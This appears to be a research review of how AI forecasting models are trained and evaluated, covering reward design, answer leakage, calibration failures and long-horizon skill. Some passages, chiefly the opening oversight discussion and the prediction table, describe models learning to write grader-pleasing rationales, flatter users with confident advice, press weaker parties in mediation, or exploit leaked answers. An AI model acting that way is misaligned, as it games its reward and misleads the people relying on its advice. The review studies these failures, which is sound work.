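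One repair is to give graders more time, AI assistants or smaller pieces of the work to check. Dividing the work assumes that someone can judge the whole from the pieces. Carlsmith doubts that a large crowd of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how small the pieces. A strategy memo can have the same problem if every paragraph is reasonable but the plan rests on a misreading of the rival.

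Developers can also have AI critics argue against each other in front of a judge. This assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an able opponent is looking for flaws. Another method is to delay feedback, so that users rate advice after seeing its real or simulated consequences. This assumes that the important consequences appear within the delay and that any simulation resembles the world.

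*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) takes a different approach and uses rubrics to score the process. One good reason to do this is that rewarding a forecast for a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalizes the outcome, as Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. If an event fails to happen once, that doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Tetlock likewise wanted good judges to pass tests of both accuracy and whether they held consistent beliefs and changed them with the evidence. Process scoring depends on the rubric rewarding methods that improve forecasts and on the model having used the reasoning it wrote down.

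Researchers can test these repairs before relying on them. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent events from a model's training data, then checking whether a proposed method of oversight leads people to the right forecasts. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in arguments to see whether graders with AI help find them, or building a simulated civilization whose future researchers can run and observe. He would train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to learn about tasks that nobody can grade. This last test is informative only if going from hard problems to ungradable ones is like going from easy problems to hard ones.

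Carlsmith is more optimistic about experimental research than about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He puts futurism and some political debate in this category, and considers humanity's record of judging such work "pretty weak". Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same kind of task, and differ from Carlsmith mostly in how much they expect from tests on easier tasks.

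### Where the predictions differ

The disagreement comes down to six questions, on which the two sides expect different evidence.

| Question | Pessimists predict | Optimists predict |
|---|---|---|
| Does skill on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones? | Gains from training fade as the horizon lengthens, because the model has learned habits that suit next month's news. | Weighing evidence and using base rates help at any horizon, so some of the gain remains on questions years away. |
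| Do convincing explanations track accuracy? | Training on graders' scores makes rationales more persuasive without making the forecasts better. | Errors make an explanation less convincing to a careful grader, so persuasiveness and accuracy rise together. |
| Do users reward quality? | Users prefer confident and agreeable advice, even when it serves them badly. | Users learn which advice helps them and return to the adviser who gives it. |
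| Do results reveal good decisions? | Luck hides the quality of a decision, so training on results rewards lucky gambles. | Luck averages out over many decisions, and simulations show what the alternatives would have produced. |
| Does agreement measure good mediation? | Mediators learn to produce vague statements or to press the weaker party to give in. | People reject settlements that treat them badly, so agreement is a useful sign of fairness and durability. |
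| Can people see failure in time? | Scores keep rising until a costly failure exposes the problem. | Withheld events and planted errors expose the problem before anyone relies on the advice. |

Optimists could be right on some of the six questions and wrong on others. Training on outcomes could produce excellent forecasters for the coming month, while mediators trained on agreement learned to write empty compromises. Different optimists also depend on different answers. Anyone who wants to train an AI on real events and then use it to advise governments about the next decade needs its short-range skill to carry over to longer forecasts. The argument that AI can improve on human advisers requires less, since an AI could do badly on several of these questions and still be better than the experts Tetlock studied. Repair depends most on the last question, because developers can't fix a measure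 until they know it has failed.

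## How models are trained to forecast and what errors the training adds

A forecaster trained on real events is scored against what happened, so it can't raise its score by impressing a grader. But its developers still have to choose the questions, decide what the model may read, and pick an algorithm that uses the outcomes to update the model. A mistake in any of these choices can teach the model something other than good forecasting. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) built an early system of this kind and reported its successes and failures in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

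### One training pipeline

The researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet money on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, reasoned in writing and then gave a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability received −1, the same as an answer that was certain and wrong.

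The researchers trained the model on the questions in date order and used each one only once. They report that a second pass causes severe overfitting, because the model memorizes how the events turned out instead of learning to forecast. In a further experiment, they mixed in 100,000 questions written by an automated system.

They tested the results on 1,265 Polymarket questions whose forecast dates came after the last training question had resolved. The best version combined seven forecasts for each question. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

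| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

After training, a fairly small model outperformed o1, a leading reasoning model when it came out. The market still led by 0.039, more than the 0.025 the model had gained. Even so, the model's forecasts contained some information that market prices didn't. In a simulation, the model bet on every question at the market price, plus a cent for costs, and made $52 on bets that cost $433. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. Where prices were far from 50%, its bets did no better than chance.

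### How a proper score produced overconfidence

The researchers started with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that has worked well for mathematics and code. Like the training in *Future-as-Label*, it takes four answers to a question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. But it then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the four rewards, which measures how widely they are spread. The result is called the answer's advantage, and training favours answers with a positive advantage.

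With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. The model's response described this as extremely unlikely and gave it a probability of 0.000, which no careful forecaster would give to something that could happen. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced the share of forecasts in these extreme ranges to 7.9%.

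To see why the division matters, suppose an event has a true chance of 90% and the model produces two forecasts, 90% and 100%.

| | Event happens (90% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Reward for saying 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, without division | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.005 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, with division | −1 | +1 | −0.8 |

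On the raw rewards, the honest forecast scores 0.01 higher on average than a forecast of 100%. It usually scores slightly lower, but it scores much higher in the rare cases when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every difference the same size, so only how often each forecast scores higher matters, and the 100% forecast does so nine times in ten.

The same thing happens in larger groups. Let p be the true chance and f the forecast around which the model's answers cluster. Without the division, the average push on the forecast is proportional to p − f, so it is zero when the forecast is right. With the division, the push is proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which doesn't depend on f. Training therefore pushes the forecast toward 100% for any event with a true chance above 50%, however high the forecast already is, and toward zero for any event with a true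 chance below 50%.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this pattern in a controlled experiment. They invented 20 categories of question, gave each a hidden rate of yes answers, and trained a minimal model to predict the rates. Standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to the lowest available value when the true rate was below 50% and to the highest when it was above. The average calibration error was 0.24 with the division and less than 0.01 without it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

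In both experiments, the model picked the more likely side about equally often with and without the division, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec used the log score as the reward but calculated that the Brier score leads to a similar bias. Their results matter for interpreting the Polymarket model because a large share of extreme forecasts isn't an error in itself, since a forecaster with excellent information would often be nearly certain.

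Without the division, the Polymarket model instead produced some answers that switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or trailed off into gibberish. For the longer run, Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and for leaving out an explanation, and a bonus for good explanations. Forecasts in the extreme bands then made up 13.1% of the total, and gibberish became less common. But the bonus made the reward depend partly on a grader's opinion again, when it was supposed to depend on events, and the paper doesn't separate the bonus's effect from that of the other measures.

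Several later projects have also dropped the division. One is described in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, although both are proper, possibly because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

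Mantic's result also depended on giving the model a prepared research summary for each question and a tool for combining scenarios. Without these, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never reached the score of an untrained model that had them.

### How answers leak into the questions

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers usually ask a model about past events it hasn't read about, which is called backtesting. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe many ways backtesting can go wrong. They write mostly about tests, but developers build training questions in much the same way, and training rewards a model for any shortcut the questions allow.

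A question can give away its answer if it resolved before its deadline. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2040. One published dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Turtel and colleagues kept such questions out of their test by using only those due to close before they assembled it. They didn't apply this rule to the training questions, so their model may have learned that questions with distant deadlines tend to resolve yes.

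Search tools also leak information about the future. Paleka and colleagues found a web page with a listed date of January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Even when the dates are right, today's search engines rank the old pages, and their rankings can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A model that trains with such a tool can learn to treat a high ranking as a clue to what will happen, which will fail when it forecasts events that haven't happened yet.

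Questions written from news reports can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

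Training on questions that leak their answers can make a forecaster worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one AI model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another select the best. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, despite explicit instructions to avoid this. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 of the unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse. The model improved when they removed the leaks, and improved more when they used only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter.

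Wrong labels cause a less obvious error, because they can teach a model to overestimate the chance of rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when an AI system with a search tool looks up how events turned out. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random. An event with a true chance of 1% will then get the label "yes" 5.9% of the time, and a model that maximizes its score will learn to answer 5.9%. If the question is whether a war will break out, the model will overstate the risk almost sixfold.

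### Copying the crowd

Many forecasting questions come from websites that also publish the crowd's current estimate, such as a market price. A model that finds this estimate can match human forecasters by copying it. Afifi and colleagues, who trained a model to do its own web searches, found that when models could see the market price, all of the forecasts moved toward it and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any improvement from training.

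In their paper's main comparison, the models did not see the market price. The small trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better), but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten both. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those with market prices between 10% and 90%, but the crowd scored 0.189 on them. Training more clearly improved calibration and the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

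The model may search less after training partly because of its training environment. To prevent leaks, Afifi and colleagues blocked any page that seemed to contain later information, so many searches returned little or nothing. They interpret the change as better discipline, because the trained model stops repeating failed searches and reasons from the information it has. In live use, where no pages are blocked, the same habit could lead it to stop searching too early.

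### Which events the training rewards

People on prediction sites ask about what interests them. Polymarket has many questions about sport and cryptocurrency, and Manifold, which uses play money, has questions such as whether the asker will go to the gym today. Automatically generated questions can also be narrow. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, the main public benchmark for AI forecasters, and found that half came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Training on such questions may improve a model's sense of base rates without teaching it much about, for example, how a negotiation will unfold.

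The Brier score also gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are close to coin flips and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. Someone who knows only these base rates averages 0.149. Perfect foresight about the rare events lowers that only to 0.125, while a moderate improvement on the coin flips, from 0.25 to 0.15, lowers it to about 0.10. A model trained on this score therefore improves its score more by getting better at toss-ups than by spotting an unlikely disaster, though governments may care more about the disaster.

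The order of the training questions affects what the model practises. If it trains on a question about who won an election and then on one about the winning party's earlier primary, it can work out the second answer from the first. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but by the time the model reaches an event in June, training has already taught it what happened in May. It therefore practises forecasting a few weeks ahead, even if its original data ended a year earlier. Paleka and colleagues conclude that training in date order teaches a model to forecast only over short horizons.

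Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on questions in date order and in random order. They compared the two on questions from a single month, and the model could read news from up to a month before each event. The result suggests that leaks between training questions did little harm in this setup, but it doesn't show that either order teaches a model to forecast events years ahead.

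### Changing the reward

Chandak and colleagues wanted a forecaster that could suggest possible answers itself, so they asked it open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave an answer and its confidence in that answer, q. A correct answer scored 2q − q² and a wrong one scored −q². This version of the Brier score is still a proper scoring rule.

Yet the model trained on this reward answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time, because unlikely guesses earned almost nothing. A guess with a chance c of being right earns c² on average if the model reports that chance accurately. At a 5% chance, that is 0.0025, compared with zero for answering "Unknown". The researchers then added a bonus of 1 for every correct answer, which raised the average for the same guess to 0.0525. The bonus doesn't depend on the reported confidence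 q, so the model still scores highest by reporting its true confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. Rewarding only correct answers, without scoring confidence, left the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by reporting zero confidence in every answer.

Another approach trains models on the market price instead of the outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, argues that single outcomes are too noisy for efficient training. Levy tested this with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model trained on the correct answers. Another trained on the results of weighted coin flips, so that an answer of 60 became "100" 60% of the time and "0" otherwise. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of the problems right and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only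 for using the right format, got about 67%, so training on noisy answers worked slightly worse than training with no feedback on the answers.

Levy then trained small models to match the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and they came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Training on real outcomes had failed because the models ended up answering 50% to every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and says this weakens the thesis's results on outcome training. The other projects show that training on outcomes can work, at least with thousands of questions.

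A market price carries more information than a single yes or no, but it is still a proxy, and a model trained on it also learns the crowd's mistakes. Levy also tested the models against prices, so the experiment doesn't show how well they predicted events. Few of the questions a foreign ministry asks have an active market. Process rubrics, like the one in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, need neither prices nor outcomes.

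### How AI forecasters compare with people now

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark on which expert human forecasters beat the best language model. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were ahead of GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101, and projected that language models would match them in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute reported that they probably already had. A system from Cassi AI had scored better than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

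These market questions are meant to test judgment about unusual events, but ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price as the forecast. The scores below are from August 2026, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

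| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest, and both pass a significance test without that correction, which is reasonable to use for them because other people had singled them out beforehand. The human forecasters also had the price, so the AI systems' access to it doesn't make comparing the two unfair. But an AI system's score on these questions depends heavily on the price, and many real decisions have no such price to use.

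The rest of the benchmark consists of questions built from economic, conflict and other data. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment objects that developers now know the question types and sources and can "teach to the test", whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

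In the Metaculus tournaments, which don't rely on old human forecasts, professionals have lost almost all of their lead over a team of the ten best bots. But in the summer 2026 results from Wilson, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

None of these rankings separates the effect of forecasting training from the effects of the rest of the system. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. A developer could improve any of those steps without training a model on outcomes.

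## Whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones

Most of the forecasters described so far learned from questions that resolve within weeks, but a foreign ministry may need to know how a rivalry will develop over ten years. Training on short-range questions may not prepare a model to forecast that far ahead, because some of the things that matter most over a decade hardly affect short-range scores.

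### What weekly scores miss

Slow trends are hard to see in weekly results. Suppose the price of farmland grows by 0.1% a week on average, while random swings typically move it by 2% up or down. A forecaster who ignores the growth will predict next week's price almost as well as one who accounts for it. Over ten years, though, the growth compounds to 68%. The random swings partly cancel out over that time, so the trend matters more than they do.

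Trends also break. An epidemic that has grown every week for two months will probably grow next week too, so a forecaster who extends the curve is right every week except the one when it turns. A forecast for a year ahead has to allow for the turn.

Weekly scores are least informative about an event that is unlikely in any one week but likely over many years. An event with a 50% chance of happening within ten years, or 520 weeks, at a constant rate has a weekly chance w of about 0.13%, since (1 − w)^520 = 0.5. A forecaster who reports this chance each week has an expected weekly Brier score of w × (1 − w), and one who always reports zero has an expected score of w. The difference is w², or about 0.000002. On a single question about the whole ten years, reporting zero gives an expected score of 0.5 and reporting 50% gives 0.25, a difference about 140,000 times as large.

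The table compares this with the log score, which Turtel and colleagues used. It shows how much worse each weekly forecast scores, on average, than forecasting the true chance would.

| Weekly forecast | Implied chance over ten years | Extra Brier penalty per week | Extra log penalty per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.000002 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.000002 | 0.0022 |
| 0.13% (true) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
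| 1% | 99.5% | 0.000075 | 0.0060 |

The log score therefore discourages forecasts of zero, but the model still needs examples of the event to learn from. A forecast of 0.01% scores slightly better than the true chance in every week without the event, and scores worse only when the event happens. Among 5,120 such weekly questions, the number in Turtel and colleagues' training set, only about seven would resolve yes. If one war sets off another, the model learns even less from those seven events than it would from seven independent ones. Developers may also set a minimum forecast to avoid infinite penalties, but the last row shows that a minimum of 1% would be far too high for this event.

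### Better at two weeks, worse at sixteen

On some kinds of data, the models that make the best short-range forecasts make the worst long-range ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this by asking up to 30 language models for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. For each question, a model gave five values, including its estimates of the 10th and 90th percentiles of the result.

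They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual result and F(z) is the forecast probability that the result is z or less. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be z or less?" The integral adds up these scores over all z, and a lower total is better.

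Suppose an outbreak reaches 600 cases. A cautious forecaster had given equal chances to 400 and 600 cases, and a bold one had given a 10% chance to 400 and a 90% chance to 100,000. The bold forecaster does better on whether cases would exceed 500, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.25, because 600 and 100,000 both count as a yes. But the cautious forecaster does far better on the number of cases, with a CRPS of 200 × 0.25 = 50 against 200 × 0.01 + 99,400 × 0.81, or about 80,500 (lower is better for both scores).

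Merrill and colleagues took each model's general capability from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting accuracy. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation under CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game | Shortest of seven horizons | +0.67 |
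| Simulated strategy game | Longest of seven horizons | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | 30–210 days | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a crash | 30–210 days | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12–48 months | −0.59 |

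The game results come from ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark built on the empire-building game Freeciv. The system freezes a game between AI players at some turn, and the forecasting models read a long report on the state of the world and forecast quantities such as each civilisation's treasury, territory and number of technologies. No model can have read the answers, because the system generates new worlds. At the longest horizon, the correlation was negative for all four quantities that often decline and positive for the other two, including the number of technologies, which can't fall.

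The simulated epidemics helped isolate the cause. Each model saw 60 days of accelerating growth as plain numbers, without being told what they were. A public health intervention later made cases fall. More capable models recognised the exponential curve and extended it more aggressively. Their lowest estimates barely moved, but their highest rose far above what happened. In the control series, growth was linear before a similar crash, and the reversal disappeared. The paper reports the control result inconsistently, as +0.61 in the main text and as a null relationship in an appendix, but neither shows more capable models doing worse. Merrill and colleagues conclude that accelerating growth and a break together cause the problem, but they didn't test accelerating growth without a break.

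The measles data are the best evidence that this happens outside simulations. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they already knew the trends had broken. For measles, they used all 1,339 pre-vaccine state-seasons with adequate records, regardless of how severe the outbreaks were. They also tested influenza, which should show the same pattern if it were common to all disease data. The influenza correlations were +0.14 on modern data and +0.22 on historical data, neither significantly different from zero. Influenza grew less explosively than the worst measles outbreaks, which fits their explanation.

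Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date raised the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although models asked directly about these episodes identified the crisis 46 times out of 48. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

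### Scale and post-training in Llama

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Post-training is the stage that includes RLHF. Each of the four models continued the same 100 epidemic series and 100 linear series. The table gives the median CRPS at 210 days.

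| Version | Epidemics | Linear growth, no crash |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger scale and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. At 70 billion parameters, post-training hardly changed the typical forecast but made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the series, and at 405 billion that share was 63%. At 16 days, no epidemic series showed an increase this large. The linear series in this comparison had no crash, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accelerating growth from the effect of the crash.

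### How yes-or-no scoring hid the failure

On yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The question format doesn't explain this. Merrill and colleagues took the numerical forecasts for the quantities that can decline and calculated from them the probability that each result would exceed a typical value. Capability had a correlation of +0.50 with performance when these probabilities were scored with the Brier score, but −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with CRPS.

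They recommend that benchmarks use CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. But their measles results suggest that the thresholds would have to be very high. They tried nine, the highest of which only a tenth of actual results exceeded, and more capable models scored better at every one. The most damaging errors were at levels above nearly all actual results, where few people would think to write a question.

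The more capable models scored worse on CRPS, but their 90% values were better calibrated. Results should fall below a model's 90% value nine times in ten. In the game, they did so only 61% of the time on average, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. These models were right to allow for higher results, but their estimates were far too high when growth stopped. Someone deciding whether to issue a warning might still prefer them, but a health ministry deciding how many hospital beds to build would need to know whether to expect 600 cases or 100,000.

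The study compares finished, general-purpose models, so it does not test whether training on short-range questions causes the failure. The models' overconfidence about growth could come from the text they learned from. The Llama comparison suggests that post-training makes the problem worse, but Meta's post-training combines RLHF with instruction tuning and other steps, so this result does not show which reward or step is responsible. The study does show that doing better at two weeks does not guarantee doing better at sixteen, even on the same data.

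### Evidence that some skill carries over

Chandak and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of training. After training their small model mostly on questions from news reports, they asked it about events up to 2028. Training made its forecasts more consistent with each other, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. A consistent forecaster, for example, never gives an event a higher chance of happening by 2027 than by 2028. In earlier research, more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. But consistent forecasts can all be wrong, and most of these questions haven't resolved yet.

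*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on accuracy. It used Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on live questions from the prediction market Kalshi, to have models forecast the same events repeatedly as the result approached. Several leading models beat the market price when the result was relatively far off. Closer to the result, the market price reflected news faster and became more accurate than the models. The models were also less accurate when forecasting further ahead, but their accuracy fell less than the market's did.

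This suggests that the models' skill isn't limited to reacting to the latest news. However, the time scale is short, with the last three hours forming a category of their own, so the results don't show how well the models would forecast years ahead. Sport also made up 76% of the events. The models saw the market price too, so their advantage may have come from correcting early prices set by few traders.

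*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers forecasts up to about six months ahead. Two models were trained to research American companies and forecast their returns. A forecast scored zero if it got the direction wrong, and up to 100 if it also got the size right.

| Model | 1–10 trading days | 21–126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
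| Trained, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3, without this training | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The trained models lost only four to six points at the longer horizons. But the training included all eight horizons in the test, from one to 126 days, so the result doesn't show that short-range practice alone was enough. Guo and colleagues also don't report the untrained versions' scores by horizon, which would show how much the training added at each.

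GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, after many of the test results were known, so it may lead at long range because it had memorised some of the prices. Its score fell sharply in later test periods, while the trained models' scores hardly changed. Its lead therefore may not show that general ability matters more than specialised training at long range. The main test also kept only cases in which the available evidence pointed towards what later happened. On all 412 candidates from the last period, the larger trained model's overall score fell from 54 to 35 but was still the highest.

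Whether larger models forecast better at long range depends heavily on whether the pattern continues. *Toto 2.0* (2026) tested five sizes of a model built specifically for numerical series on artificial mixtures of waves, up to 8,192 steps ahead. The smallest soon produced flat or noisy forecasts, while the two largest kept the pattern throughout. Scale helped because the waves never changed. In Merrill and colleagues' study, the larger Llama models did worse on epidemics whose patterns changed.

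### How far ahead people can forecast

Records of human forecasts might show whether long-range skill is possible, but good records are rare. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant data.

Tetlock had also asked some of his experts about the more distant future, and in 2022 he could score their 25-year forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988 and 1997, the experts had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders.

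On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other experts 0.057. Using the overall rate at which countries went nuclear as the forecast for every country would have scored about 0.078. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, so specialist knowledge didn't help. Each additional year added about 0.002 to the error on nuclear questions and 0.005 on borders, so how quickly accuracy fades depends on the subject. The follow-up *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* found that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew with the length of the forecast. Given one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, they gave the first a higher chance about 97% of the time.

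These results come from only 47 forecasters and a handful of events. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects that people had a reasonable chance of forecasting well. Even then, someone with a good short-range estimate can get the long-range one wrong. If a nuclear war had a constant 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier findings that people underestimate how quickly such risks add up.

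Records of technology forecasts are mixed. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had US Army scientists judge 81 predictions from the 1990s about technology in 2020, and rated the predictions' overall accuracy as quite high. They also cite a study in which 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. However, Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, while the other study required forecasters to get the date roughly right.

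A good short-range record also doesn't settle arguments about the distant future. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together superforecasters and specialists in threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed its views much.

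### An experiment that would settle the question

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model on questions that resolve within weeks and another on the same number of questions that resolve after years. They would give a third copy no forecasting training, then test all three on the same events at many horizons.

If the copy trained on short questions beat the untrained copy at one week but not at five years, its skill would not have carried over. The five-year results of the copy trained on long questions would help explain why. If that copy did well, the events were predictable and short-range practice had failed to teach the necessary skill. If it also did badly, the events might be too hard to predict.

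*ForecastBench* has suitable test questions, since it includes each data-based question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. Researchers would need to compare each score with a simple baseline for the same horizon, because distant events are usually harder to predict. They would also need CRPS or a similar score to detect the errors that Merrill and colleagues found. But the first ten-year questions, from 2024, won't resolve until 2034, and training on past long-range questions risks using events covered in the model's earlier training data.

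A simulated world avoids both problems. Researchers could train a model on the shortest horizon in ForecastBench-Sim and test it on the longest without waiting years for the answers. They could also replay the same world many times, with and without a sudden break. If the model failed the long-range test, that would be a strong warning about training on short questions. If it succeeded, researchers still wouldn't know whether a skill learned in a strategy game applies to world politics. Only real long-range events could answer that, and, as Shulman pointed out, they all come from a single history.

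## Whether explanations that convince graders are more accurate

When a forecast won't resolve for years, people have little to judge it by except its rationale. Judging by rationale works only if convincing rationales tend to come with accurate forecasts. Records from forecasting tournaments show how closely the two are related when people write the rationales. Most evidence on models trained to convince a grader comes from other tasks, such as reading comprehension, school mathematics and medicine.

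### Sixty markers of good and bad reasoning

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The researchers took 55,463 forecasts with rationales from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. They listed sixty markers of good or bad reasoning, such as using statistics, relying on gut feeling or oversimplifying. GPT-4o read each forecast with its rationale and scored every marker from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The researchers used a statistical model to combine these into a single score, and tested it on forecasts they hadn't used to fit the model.

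The measure of accuracy compared a forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question. The marker score had a correlation of 0.19 with this measure. The correlation rose to 0.51 after averaging over all of a forecaster's questions in a season, because luck averages out over many questions.

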